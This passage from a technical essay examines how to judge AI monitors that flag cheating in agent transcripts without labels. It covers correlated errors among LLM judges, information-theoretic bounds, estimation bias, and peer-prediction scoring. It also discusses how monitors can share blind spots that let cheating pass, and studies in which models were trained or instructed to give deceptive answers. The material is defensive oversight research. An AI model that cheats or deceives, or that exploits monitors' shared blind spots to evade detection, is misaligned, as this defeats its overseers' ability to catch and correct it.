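This number cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, however many judges the developer adds. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would produce fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if errors were independent.

When Kohli analysed each true answer separately, the panel was still worth only 1.9 to 2.4 independent judges. Conditional independence concerns errors among cases with the same truth, and separating the answers removes any correlation that could come from some being harder to get right than others. Dawid and Skene's method did not help, choosing the right answer for 70.7% of items compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote.

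Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, since people often disagree about such sentences. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7. On a separate test of choosing the better of two responses, where the right choice was fixed in advance, the average correlation was 0.44, the same as in the 20% row of the table above, where the uncorrected limit fails.

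Choosing monitors from different companies reduces shared errors only slightly compared with choosing different models from the same company. In Kohli's main test, the average correlation was 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. The three most correlated pairs all came from different families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the overall average to 0.46. The gain from using different models is larger for a developer who would otherwise run copies of a single model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. At those correlations, ten copies would be equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to 2.2.

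A high correlation can result from how error is defined, rather than from shared errors in this sense. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so the same outcome is subtracted from each model's forecast. Under this definition, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, although their forecasts would share no information.

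A monitor can also share errors with the model it grades. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure the similarity of two models as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. They had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers, without access to the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this arose because the more similar models were also more accurate, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after adjusting for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions,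 by 51% to 41%.

If a developer builds two monitors from the same model family as the agent, both may accept the same bad reasoning and agree that nothing is wrong. Goel et al. and Kim et al. both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The models they studied are now old, so current monitors may share more errors than their results suggest.

### Shared errors and difficult cases

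In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question how much of this agreement is excessive. To reanalyse the kind of data that Kim and colleagues used, they fitted a statistical model that gives each question a difficulty and each language model an ability. Most of the correlations between language models then shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative. The language models seemed to err together largely because some questions were hard for all of them.

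However, Jo and colleagues have to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. When they included only OpenAI models, the correlations among those models almost disappeared, because any question that all of them missed looked difficult. The correlations reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some hidden property of the questions would, if known, make the models independent.

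Kohli also adjusted for difficulty, but measured it by how much people disagreed about each item. The adjustment explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or about 14% with finer categories. The two results are compatible if language models and people find different questions hard.

Conditional independence also fails when the same transcripts are hard for both monitors, but the cause of the shared errors affects which of the developer's conclusions still hold. Suppose half the transcripts are easy and both monitors always judge them correctly. On the hard half, each monitor errs 40% of the time, independently of the other. Half the transcripts in each group contain cheating. Each monitor's overall error rate is then 20%, and the two agree on 76% of transcripts. A developer who assumed conditional independence would calculate an error rate of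 14%, which is too low. The original lower limit still holds, because the monitors share 0.20 bits of information with each other and each provides 0.28 bits about whether a transcript contains cheating.

In this balanced setting, where errors are equally common on cheating and harmless transcripts, the monitors cannot correlate with each other more than M1 correlates with the truth, provided neither monitor is worse than chance at any level of difficulty. If c₁ and c₂ are the monitors' correlations with the truth at a given level, then the correlation between the monitors is the average of c₁c₂ over all levels, and M1's correlation with the truth is the average of c₁. Since c₁ is never negative and c₂ never exceeds 1, the first average cannot exceed the second. This limit can fail if some transcripts fool both monitors more often than not. The 51 items that all nine of Kohli's judges got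 wrong suggest that such cases exist.

### Finding monitors that share errors

With four or more monitors, some shared errors become visible in the verdicts. In the earlier example with three monitors, M2 and M3 shared errors that raised the correlation between them from 0.24 to 0.48, and nothing in the verdicts revealed it. Suppose the developer adds M4, whose correlation with the truth is 0.5. If all four monitors are independent given the truth, every way of dividing them into two pairs gives the same product of correlations:

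| Pairs | Independent errors | M2 and M3 share errors |
|---|---|---|
| M1 with M2, M3 with M4 | 0.48 × 0.20 = 0.096 | 0.096 |
| M1 with M3, M2 with M4 | 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.096 | 0.096 |
| M1 with M4, M2 with M3 | 0.40 × 0.24 = 0.096 | 0.40 × 0.48 = 0.192 |

The mismatch shows that the assumption has failed. It also narrows the shared errors to one of two pairs, M2 and M3 or M1 and M4, and adding more monitors could show which. The 2015 method of Jaffe and colleagues adds up such mismatches over many sets of four to find groups of classifiers that share errors. When they tested it on data from a competition to detect DNA mutations, the groups it found without labels resembled those found using the true labels.

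Like FUSE's independence check, however, this comparison would reveal nothing if every monitor responded only to length.

A developer can also try to choose monitors that are less likely to share errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a way to do this with a file compressor. If two models' responses to a prompt compress much better together than apart, the responses share a lot of structure. Tieman and Markou remove the shared structure that response length and character frequencies would predict, which they estimate by shuffling the text.

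They applied the measure to 38 models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts, then tested the same models on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs with less structure in common were less likely to give the same wrong answers, with an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Panels of five models chosen for diversity on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than panels of similar ability. The measure is useful for choosing between monitors, but the results don't suggest that the chosen models err independently.

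### Conditioning on a cheap signal

If the developer suspects a particular cause of shared errors and can observe it, they can remove its effect. Call the suspected cause Z, which here is whether a transcript is long. If the monitors are independent once both T and Z are fixed, the data processing inequality applies separately to the long transcripts and the short ones. Averaging the two gives

I(M1;M2|Z) ≤ I(T;M1|Z)

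The developer can estimate the left side without labels. It is zero for two monitors that flag exactly the long transcripts, because each gives the same verdict on every transcript in a group. The right side is the information M1 gives about cheating beyond what length gives. If cheating is more common in long transcripts, the developer does not count information available from length alone as coming from the monitor.

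Zhang and colleagues use this idea to detect paid workers who copy their answers from language models. The employer asks a language model the same questions and uses its answers as Z. It then scores workers by the correlated agreement rule, but measures chance agreement only across questions that the model gave the same answer to. Workers who only copy should score close to zero.

This works fully only if Z captures everything the workers' shared source contributes. In the earlier example, two monitors each misjudged the length of 10% of transcripts, agreed on 82% and shared 0.32 bits. If the developer's own record of length is also wrong 10% of the time, independently, conditioning on it reduces the shared information only to 0.09 bits, even though the true figure for information about cheating is zero.

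Zhang and colleagues found such leftovers in practice. They had five language models label 3,459 social media comments for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity, and 10,461 pairs of responses for which was better. They then measured how much total-variation information two sets of labels shared after conditioning on a further set from one of the same models. (Their measure omits the factor of ½ used earlier.)

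| Source of the two sets of labels | Preferences between responses | Hatefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, run twice | 0.23–0.26 | 0.03–0.08 |
| Two different models | 0.06–0.20 | 0.004–0.06 |
| Two people | 0.23–0.29 | 0.16–0.19 |

The correlations between models usually remained, although for some pairs they were very small on hatefulness. This undermines the method's strongest guarantee, which covers workers who form their own judgement and then blend it with a model's answer. A weaker guarantee covers workers who only copy or guess on some questions. It requires two people to share more information after conditioning than either two models or a model and a person do. This condition held in almost every comparison. The exception among pairs of models was GPT-4 run twice on the preference data, which scored 0.26, compared with 0.23 for two people.

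The score was good at detecting simulated cheaters, who copied from GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. On the preference data, a genuine worker outscored a cheater 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the score without conditioning and 68% for Dawid and Skene's method. The employer in these simulations also used GPT-4, which favours the conditioned score.

A developer could similarly use a small monitor's verdict as Z, to see what two stronger monitors share beyond it. A positive result would still be ambiguous, because the stronger monitors may share errors that the small one does not make. Conditioning on Z also removes any information about cheating that the small monitor provides, so a low result would not show that the stronger monitors are poor.

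### What disagreement rules out

Disagreement between two monitors limits how accurate they can both be, regardless of how their errors are related. If they disagree on six of ten transcripts, they cannot both be more than 70% accurate on those ten.

If the monitors agree on all ten transcripts, they must be equally accurate on those transcripts, but anywhere from none to all ten of their shared verdicts could be wrong.

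*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) generalizes this reasoning. The method lists every possible number of cases with each true label, together with every score a monitor could then have achieved, and keeps the combinations that fit the observed verdicts. For one monitor and ten transcripts, there are 286 combinations before we see the verdicts. If the monitor flags four transcripts, between zero and four of its flags can be right, and between zero and six of its decisions not to flag can be right, which leaves 5 × 7 = 35 combinations.

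The method can raise an alarm using only the number of transcripts each monitor flags. Suppose one monitor flags two of the ten transcripts and the other flags eight, and the developer requires each to have true positive and true negative rates above 50%.

- **Five or more transcripts contain cheating:** The monitor with two flags can catch at most two of them, so its true positive rate is at most 40%.
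- **Five or fewer contain cheating:** At least five are harmless, and the monitor with eight flags leaves at most two of those unflagged, so its true negative rate is at most 40%.

At least one monitor must fail the requirement, but the developer cannot tell which. Comparing only totals can also miss obvious problems. If each monitor flags five transcripts, the totals are consistent with both being perfect, even if the monitors flag opposite halves of the set. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that comparing the verdicts case by case would reveal such a conflict.

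The method's main demonstration uses 25 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's creators each judged whether the first answer was better, the second was better or they were tied. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the totals would set off any alarm that required both graders to be right more than 46% of the time on every type of case. This appears to be a mistake, because the published totals allow both graders to do much better:

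| | First better | Second better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A possible set of true answers | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| Panel's verdicts | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Most the panel could have right | 5 (83%) | 10 (67%) | 4 (100%) |
| GPT-4's verdicts | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Most GPT-4 could have right | 4 (67%) | 15 (100%) | 3 (75%) |

The totals therefore rule out only accuracy requirements stricter than two-thirds. Measured against the majority view of other human experts, the panel was right on one of the four cases where the first answer was better, and GPT-4 was right on about 14% of the ties. An alarm set at 50% would not have gone off, even though both graders were well below 50% on at least one type of case.

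## Estimating mutual information from limited data

The limits in the previous sections assume the frequencies of the verdicts are known. In practice the developer has only a sample of transcripts, and chance alone makes unrelated monitors look slightly related. When cheating is rare, this spurious information can exceed the real information.

### The estimate from a table of verdicts

The simplest estimate, the *plug-in estimate*, puts the observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information. Suppose two monitors with the error rates of the running case read 1,000 transcripts, about ten of which contain cheating:

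| | M2 flags | M2 does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M1 flags** | 11 | 48 | 59 |
| **M1 does not flag** | 48 | 893 | 941 |
| **Total** | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

If the monitors were unrelated, both would flag about 59 × 59/1,000 = 3.5 transcripts. Each cell contributes its observed share times the logarithm of the observed count over the expected one:

0.011 log₂(11/3.5) + 2 × 0.048 log₂(48/55.5) + 0.893 log₂(893/885.5) ≈ 0.0090 bits

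The true figure is 0.0083 bits. The plug-in estimate tends to be too high. If two monitors are unrelated, for example, their true mutual information is zero, but a sample rarely has exactly the proportions that independence predicts, and any departure from them makes the estimate positive. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, note that averaging over repeated experiments reduces random error but not this bias.

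For a table with r rows and c columns, the bias is approximately

(r−1)(c−1)/(2N ln 2) bits

where N is the number of transcripts and (r−1)(c−1) is the number of cells that can vary freely once the totals are fixed. For two yes-or-no monitors and 1,000 transcripts, this is 1/(2 × 1,000 × 0.693), or about 0.0007 bits. Subtracting it lowers the estimate above to 0.0083. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) reports a test of this correction on unrelated yes-or-no variables, with 2,000 simulated samples at each of five sizes from 50 to 1,000. The corrected average was close to zero at every size.

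The sign of the bias is easy to get wrong. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) gives the bias as negative and so adds the correction instead of subtracting it, which would double the error. The paper uses so much data that this should hardly affect its results.

### When cheating is rare

When two monitors' verdicts are weakly related, their mutual information is close to φ²/(2 ln 2) bits, where φ is the correlation between the verdicts. This follows from the relation in the title of *Mutual Information second order expansion is the Pearson's chi-square statistic* (2026). The bias is 1/(2N ln 2), so it equals the true mutual information when φ is about 1/√N, which is 0.03 for 1,000 transcripts.

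The covariance of two conditionally independent monitors, p(1−p)J₁J₂, is nearly proportional to the base rate when cheating is rare. The table shows how the results for the pair of monitors in the running example change as the base rate falls. The last column gives the number of transcripts at which the covariance is three times the standard error it would have if the monitors were unrelated.

| Base rate | Covariance | I(M1;M2), bits | Bias at 1,000 transcripts, relative to I(M1;M2) | Transcripts needed |
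|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.116 | 0.29 | 0.002 | 20 |
| 1% | 0.0072 | 0.0083 | 0.09 | 530 |
| 0.1% | 0.00072 | 0.00015 | 4.8 | 40,000 |
| 0.06% | 0.00043 | 0.000056 | 13 | 110,000 |

Lowering the base rate from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the number of transcripts the developer needs by about 75. The covariance falls tenfold, but its standard error for a given sample size barely changes, because most flags are false alarms and those remain as common as before. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so offsetting the smaller covariance takes far more than ten times as many transcripts.

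Reducing false alarms makes it much easier to detect a relation between two monitors. Suppose a developer runs two independent copies of Monitor B, which catches half the cheating and flags one harmless transcript in a thousand. At a base rate of 0.1%, unrelated monitors with the same alarm rates would both flag about two transcripts in a million, so even one joint flag is good evidence of a relation. The developer has a 95% chance of seeing a joint flag within about 12,000 transcripts.

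At a base rate of 0.06%, each of the two monitors in the running example provides 0.0021 bits of information about cheating, but the two share only 0.000056 bits with each other. So even with unlimited transcripts, the developer could certify less than 3% of the information each monitor provides. At a base rate of 1%, the developer could certify about a quarter.

With total-variation mutual information, the share is still 85%, but the plug-in estimate is also biased upwards because it adds up absolute differences. At the alarm rates in the last row, the estimate from 1,000 transcripts would average about 0.0024 for two unrelated monitors, nearly three times the real figure of 0.0009 for that row. The covariance is better to estimate first for yes-or-no monitors because it keeps its sign, so positive and negative errors cancel on average.

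### Shuffling, correcting and resampling

Before estimating how much information two monitors share, the developer should check that they share any. The developer can leave M1's verdicts in place, shuffle M2's among the transcripts and recompute the estimate. Shuffling preserves both alarm rates but destroys any relation between the verdicts, so repeating it many times shows what estimates chance alone produces. For the 1,000 transcripts above, the shuffled estimates would average about 0.0007 bits, and about one in twenty would exceed 0.0028 bits. The actual estimate, 0.0090 bits, is well above that.

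Neuroscientists use the same method. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* describes shuffling each cell's data 100 times, using the average shuffled value as the bias, and counting a cell as informative only if its real value exceeded the highest shuffled value. For monitors, passing this test shows that the verdicts are related, but not that they concern cheating.

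The developer can then correct the bias by subtracting either the formula's value or the shuffled average. The two nearly agree for a two-by-two table, but the shuffled average tends to be too large for larger tables with strongly related variables. Lorenz and colleagues explain that the bias grows with the number of combinations that can occur, and shuffling creates combinations that the real relation rules out. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* describes the shuffled correction as slightly conservative when the true information is high. Such an underestimate is acceptable if the developer wants a lower limit.

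The developer can then use a *bootstrap* to put an interval around the estimate. The developer draws 1,000 transcripts with replacement from the original 1,000, keeping the two verdicts on each transcript together, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this thousands of times. Each resampled table adds chance variation to the variation already in the sample, so the bootstrap estimates have twice the bias of the original estimate and need twice the correction.

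For rare events, the wide interval is usually a bigger problem than the bias. Only 11 transcripts in the table have two flags. With the same alarm rates, 6 such transcripts would give an estimate of 0.0013 bits and 16 would give 0.022 bits, and chance could easily produce any count in that range. The estimate could therefore vary about seventeenfold, while the bias is only 0.0007 bits.

A bootstrap interval is also a poor test of whether the monitors are related. Plug-in estimates can't be negative, so before correction the interval will nearly always be above zero, even for unrelated monitors. The usual normal approximation also fails when the monitors are unrelated. *On the use of Mutual Information for Testing Independence* (2025) attributes this to the gradient of mutual information, which is zero at independence. The developer should use the shuffles to decide whether the monitors are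 related, and the bootstrap to judge how strongly.

All of this assumes that the transcripts are independent. Suppose the 1,000 transcripts are ten attempts at each of 100 tasks. Some feature of a task may lead a monitor to flag all ten attempts. In the extreme case where every attempt at a task gets the same verdicts, the sample is equivalent to only 100 independent transcripts and the bias is 0.007 bits, almost as much as the real information of 0.0083 bits. The developer should therefore resample whole tasks in the bootstrap, and shuffle by exchanging whole blocks of verdicts between tasks with the same number of attempts. Shuffling single transcripts would break up the blocks and make the chance baseline too low.

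### Scores and written reports

If two monitors each score transcripts from 0 to 100, the table of their joint scores has 10,201 cells, and with 1,000 transcripts most are empty. The bias formula then gives a bias of 7.2 bits, more than the 6.7 bits a score can carry, so the formula can't be used even to correct the estimate.

Grouping the scores into five bands reduces the bias to about 0.012 bits. Since grouping cannot add information, a lower limit calculated from the bands also holds for the ungrouped scores. The developer has to choose the bands before seeing how the two monitors' scores are related, or the choice will exaggerate the relationship.

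The problem is worse for written reports, because two reports are hardly ever identical. If all 1,000 reports from each monitor are different, every pair occurs once and the plug-in estimate is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The estimate would be the same if the reports were shuffled, even though shuffling breaks any link between the paired reports.

### What any method can certify

A cleverer method could use the content of the reports, but there is a limit to what it can guarantee. Suppose a developer wants a procedure that takes N pairs of reports and returns a lower bound on their mutual information. They want the bound to be correct at least 99% of the time whatever the distribution of the reports. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that with 50 or more pairs, the number returned will, with a probability of at least 96%,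 be no more than

2 ln N + 5 nats

For 1,000 pairs, this is 18.8 nats, or 27 bits. For a million pairs it is only 47 bits.

The proof starts from the fact that mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so any lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. It then constructs a substitute for the true distribution. The substitute keeps the kN² most common outcomes, where k is a number we can choose, and replaces all the rarer ones with kN² equally likely outcomes that have the same total probability. The substitute has only 2kN² outcomes, so its entropy is at most log(2kN²).

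A sample of N draws is very unlikely to contain any rare outcome twice. With N = 1,000 and k = 100, there are about 500,000 pairs of draws, and each pair has at most a one in 100 million chance of being the same rare outcome, so the chance of any repeat is at most 0.5%. Without repeats, the real distribution and the impostor produce the same pattern of counts. A procedure that must be right about the impostor cannot return more than log(2kN²). Because the counts follow the same pattern, it cannot return more for the real distribution either.

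Robertson and Koyejo extend the argument to other measures, including the total-variation measure that they use in experiments on text. Their ceilings are

- log(2kN²) for Shannon's measure
- 1 − 1/(2kN²) for total variation

Each ceiling holds with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/k, where δ is the share of samples in which the lower bound is allowed to be wrong. A larger k makes the ceiling more certain but also higher. With k = 100 and δ = 1%, the probability is at least 98%. For N = 1,000, 2kN² is 200 million, so the Shannon ceiling is 27.6 bits and the total-variation ceiling is 0.999999995. The maximum total variation is 1 when there are many possible reports (½ for yes-or-no verdicts), so its ceiling is hardly a restriction.

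If two monitors' reports shared 100 bits, certifying all 100 by Shannon's measure would require at least 80 trillion pairs at this k. Total variation avoids this problem partly because its scale compresses large differences in shared information. Two reports that always name the same one of 32 equally likely topics share 5 bits and have a total variation of 0.97. If they shared 100 bits in the same way, it would be almost exactly 1. So a developer who certifies a value near 1 doesn't know how many bits the reports share.

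### What the worst case leaves open

These results are upper limits, and even when a limit is high, there may be no method that gets near it. With 1,000 transcripts, a total-variation estimate may still have a wide margin of error, as the yes-or-no example showed. The limits also don't matter for yes-or-no verdicts, because these can share at most 1 bit. The developer's difficulty with those verdicts is the small number of joint flags.

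The ceilings also do not show that large estimates of mutual information are wrong on typical data. The proof relies on a distribution constructed to be indistinguishable from the true one, and ordinary text need not resemble it. Robertson and Koyejo's version covers only procedures that count how often pairs occur and ignore the content of the reports.

McAllester and Stratos themselves propose an estimator without a guarantee. It fits one model that predicts a text on its own and another that predicts it from its partner, then subtracts the second model's average surprise from the first's. They applied it to several kinds of paired text:

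| Pairs | Estimate, bits |
|---|---|
| Related news articles | 120.3 |
| The same articles, shuffled | −2.4 |
| English and German translations | 54.7 |
| The same translations, shuffled | −2.6 |

The true value for shuffled pairs is zero, so the estimator was wrong by about 2.5 bits. An error that size hardly matters when related articles share about 120 bits, but it would make the estimator useless for measuring how much information a report gives about cheating, which cannot exceed 1 bit.

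### Recent tests of neural estimators

Many current methods train a neural network to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones, then estimate mutual information from how well it does. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof that was meant to show that one well-known method, MINE, needs only a moderate amount of data.

These methods work very well in some settings. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) recovered 4 bits almost exactly from 256 pairs of 500-dimensional data, because only ten hidden variables connected the two sides. When 100 or 500 hidden variables carried the same 4 bits, the estimates were still too low with about 100,000 pairs. InfoNCE, a popular method, also levelled off near 7 bits when the true value was 8. Its estimate in bits cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of pairs it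 compares at once, which was 128, so its limit was 7 bits.

Their main practical advice is to run a check that doesn't require knowing the true value. The developer splits the data into two, three and more parts, estimates the information in each part, and sees how the average changes as the parts get smaller. If the average changes linearly, extending the line gives an estimate for unlimited data. If not, they recommend reporting that the estimation failed. On 16,384 pairs of noisy handwritten digits that shared only the digit's identity, the method gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, and the true value was about 3.3 bits.

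*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese et al., 2026) compared three families of estimators and found that none was best overall. Simple methods based on the distances between neighbouring data points beat classifier-based networks in low dimensions and used much less computation, but they needed too much computation to run on raw images. Methods based on generative models worked best when mutual information was high but were the worst with small samples, where they tended to overestimate it. In tests on synthetic data, InfoNCE's average error fell from about 3 with 100 samples to 1.1 with 2,000, then hardly improved with 10,000.

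Foresti and colleagues also designed a test in which one outcome dominates and the informative outcomes are rare, because this makes estimates more variable. A monitor for rare cheating produces this kind of data. The monitor in the running case provides 0.033 bits of information about cheating, roughly a quarter of the margin of error in the handwritten-digit test.

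## Scoring free-text outputs by the information they share

Many evaluations produce text, such as a critique of an agent's work or a review of a paper, instead of a verdict. Counting matching pairs does not work for text, so Robertson and Koyejo have a language model read two responses and judge whether they concern the same source.

### A critic that looks for a shared source

The developer first collects real pairs, each made up of two responses to the same source, such as two critiques of one transcript. They then make shuffled pairs by combining responses to different sources. A language model, the *critic*, reads each pair without knowing which kind it is, and accepts the pair if the two responses seem to share a source. The score is

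share of real pairs accepted − share of shuffled pairs accepted

A critic that accepts 90% of real pairs and 20% of shuffled ones gives a score of 0.70.

This score is a lower bound on the total-variation mutual information between the responses. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between their probabilities for any set of outcomes. The pairs the critic accepts are one such set, and the score is the gap for that set, so it cannot exceed the distance. The bound is exact for an ideal critic, which accepts a pair whenever it is more likely to occur as a real pair than as a shuffled one. In the earlier example of two reports that always name the same one of 32 equally likely topics, a critic that compares topics accepts every real pair and 1 in 32 shuffled pairs, so its score reaches the full 0.97.

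A poor critic lowers the score, but the bound still holds, apart from sampling error. With 500 pairs of each kind, a score of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.04. The developer has to finalize the critic's instructions before seeing these pairs, or the score will be too high.

The score has the same form as Youden's J, but the 90% and 20% are the critic's error rates at matching responses, not the monitor's error rates at detecting cheating. Suppose two monitors write reports on coding transcripts, and each report lists the files the agent edited and then concludes that the agent did nothing wrong. The critic can match the reports by their file names, so the score can be close to 1 even though both monitors miss every case of cheating.

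A high score can reveal this problem. If two reports were related only through whether the agent cheated, their total-variation mutual information could be at most 2p(1−p), where p is the base rate of cheating. This is the mutual information of that yes-or-no fact with itself. It is never above 0.5, and is only 0.02 at a base rate of 1%. Reports that score 0.70 must therefore share some other information.

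### Estimating shared information from word probabilities

An earlier method uses a language model's probabilities instead of its judgement. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, introduced GEM, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information. It measures how much easier a second response, the *reference*, is to predict after reading the first:

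log₂ p(reference | response) − log₂ p(reference)

If reading the response doubles the probability of each word in a 100-word reference, the score is 100 bits. The reference can be another fallible response to the same source. If the probabilities are right, the average score over many pairs is the Shannon mutual information between response and reference.

One response may also help predict the other because they share a style or merely a topic. GEM reduces the effect of shared style by having a language model rewrite both responses in a standard one. A variant, GEM-S, addresses shared topics by conditioning both probabilities on a synopsis, such as a paper's abstract. A review then gets no credit for information that is already in the abstract. This is the same idea as conditioning two monitors' verdicts on an easily obtained signal.

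In Xu and colleagues' tests, adding the same meaningless sentences to every response raised the scores from a GPT-4o judge but not those from GEM. But GEM requires the model's probability for each word, which some companies do not provide, while the same-source critic requires only an answer.

### A test with 30 kinds of agent

Robertson and Koyejo tested the critic on two translation datasets, seven summarization datasets and one dataset of machine-learning paper reviews. For each source, they gave GPT-4o-mini about 30 different instructions and treated each resulting responder as a separate agent. Good-faith agents did the task faithfully or changed only the style, for example by writing poetically. Problematic agents distorted the content or made little effort. One altered facts, another hinted at conspiracies absent from the article, and a third wrote three bullet points of at most five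 words each.

GPT-4o-mini also served as the critic and as a judge of quality, with and without access to the source. Two other methods, an estimate of mutual information similar to GEM and an earlier peer-prediction score called GPPM, used word probabilities from Llama 3.3-70B.

The main result is an effect size, the difference in standard deviations between the average scores of good-faith and problematic agents. The paper reports mean effect sizes of 5.20 for the critic, 2.70 for GPPM and 1.87 for the mutual information estimate. (Averaging its published figures for each domain gives 5.3, 2.4 and 2.0.) The table shows averages for each kind of task.

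| Method | Translation | Summaries | Paper reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-source critic | 3.2 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| GPPM | 0.7 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Mutual information from word probabilities | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Judge that sees the source | 3.0 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Judge that does not | −0.2 | 0.7 | −1.7 |

The judge without the source preferred the problematic reviews. But a developer grading critiques of transcripts usually has the transcripts, so the judge with the source is the fairer comparison. It beat the critic on one of the translation datasets, Opus Books (3.50 against 3.08), and on summaries of medical papers (8.14 against 6.53). The judge led on the same two datasets by a wider margin when Llama 3.3-70B replaced GPT-4o-mini in both roles.

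With an effect size of 5, the two groups hardly overlap when compared by averages over many agents. Robertson and Koyejo also tested individual pairs of responses by calculating the AUC, which here is the chance that a pair of faithful responses scores higher than a pair with one faithful and one problematic response. Guessing gives 0.5. The critic's AUC was between 0.70 and 0.77 in nine domains and 0.54 on paper reviews. The judge with the source averaged 0.66 over all ten domains, compared with 0.73 for the critic, and was ahead only on Opus Books. An AUC of 0.73 is useful for comparing groups but too low for deciding whether a particular response is sound.

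Averaging each agent's scores over many items makes them much more reliable. Robertson (2025), in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, used such averages to separate 4 faithful agents from 15 problematic ones on the medical summaries, with an AUC of 0.98. The follow-up also reduces the number of scores needed by modelling each score as the agent's ability minus the item's difficulty. With a third of the scores, the AUC was 0.97, and the ranking of agents had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking from the full set. On paper reviews, however, the AUC was only 0.65 even after averaging.

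Robertson and Koyejo also made four superficial changes to summaries of Reddit posts:

| Change | Critic's AUC | AUC of judge with source | Change in critic's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.66 | – |
| Switching the case of every fifth letter | 0.71 | 0.60 | +0.07 |
| Adding formatting tags | 0.75 | 0.67 | +0.08 |
| Padding with a row of Xs | 0.76 | 0.65 | +0.03 |
| Inserting short codes at intervals | 0.71 | 0.54 | +0.11 |

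The critic's AUC stayed above 0.70, but its raw scores rose without any improvement in the summaries. The data processing inequality implies that switching the case of letters cannot increase the information two summaries share. The score can still rise because an imperfect critic detects only part of that information, and changing the text may affect how much it detects. A developer therefore can't treat a higher score as an improvement if the response format has also changed.

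GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3-70B date from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to how current models would perform as critics or judges.

### Predicting one model's answer from another's

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction both to evaluate language models and to train them. Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question. A separate model, the *expert*, estimates the probability of one participant's answer, first without seeing another participant's answer and then after seeing it. The second participant's score is the increase in log probability, as in GEM. Every participant takes a turn as the one being scored and as the one whose answer is predicted. Before each prediction, the expert sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so it can learn how they tend to respond.

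The expert can be much weaker than the participants. In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over answers with low ones, using 120,000 pairs. This second stage recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, and it worked better than training on the scores of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

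The deception tests compared honest participants with copies of the same model instructed to give false but convincing answers. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. Ordinary judges did worse than chance at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the participants were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction tended to improve as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert.

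Qiu and colleagues attribute this to how much the expert depends on the answer it reads. A capable expert can work out much of the target answer alone, so reading a misleading answer does little harm. Whether the answer is honest or deceptive makes more difference when the expert is weak and has to rely on it. They found the same trend with a model that ordinary training on human feedback had taught to mislead people.

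The trend is not smooth, though. With Qwen2.5-7B as the participant, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on the following shares of questions:

| Expert's parameters | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|
| 0.36 billion | 79% |
| 0.5 billion | 80% |
| 1.5 billion | 77% |
| 3 billion | 44% |
| 7 billion | 74% |

A developer who happened to choose the expert with 3 billion parameters would have favoured the deceptive copy.

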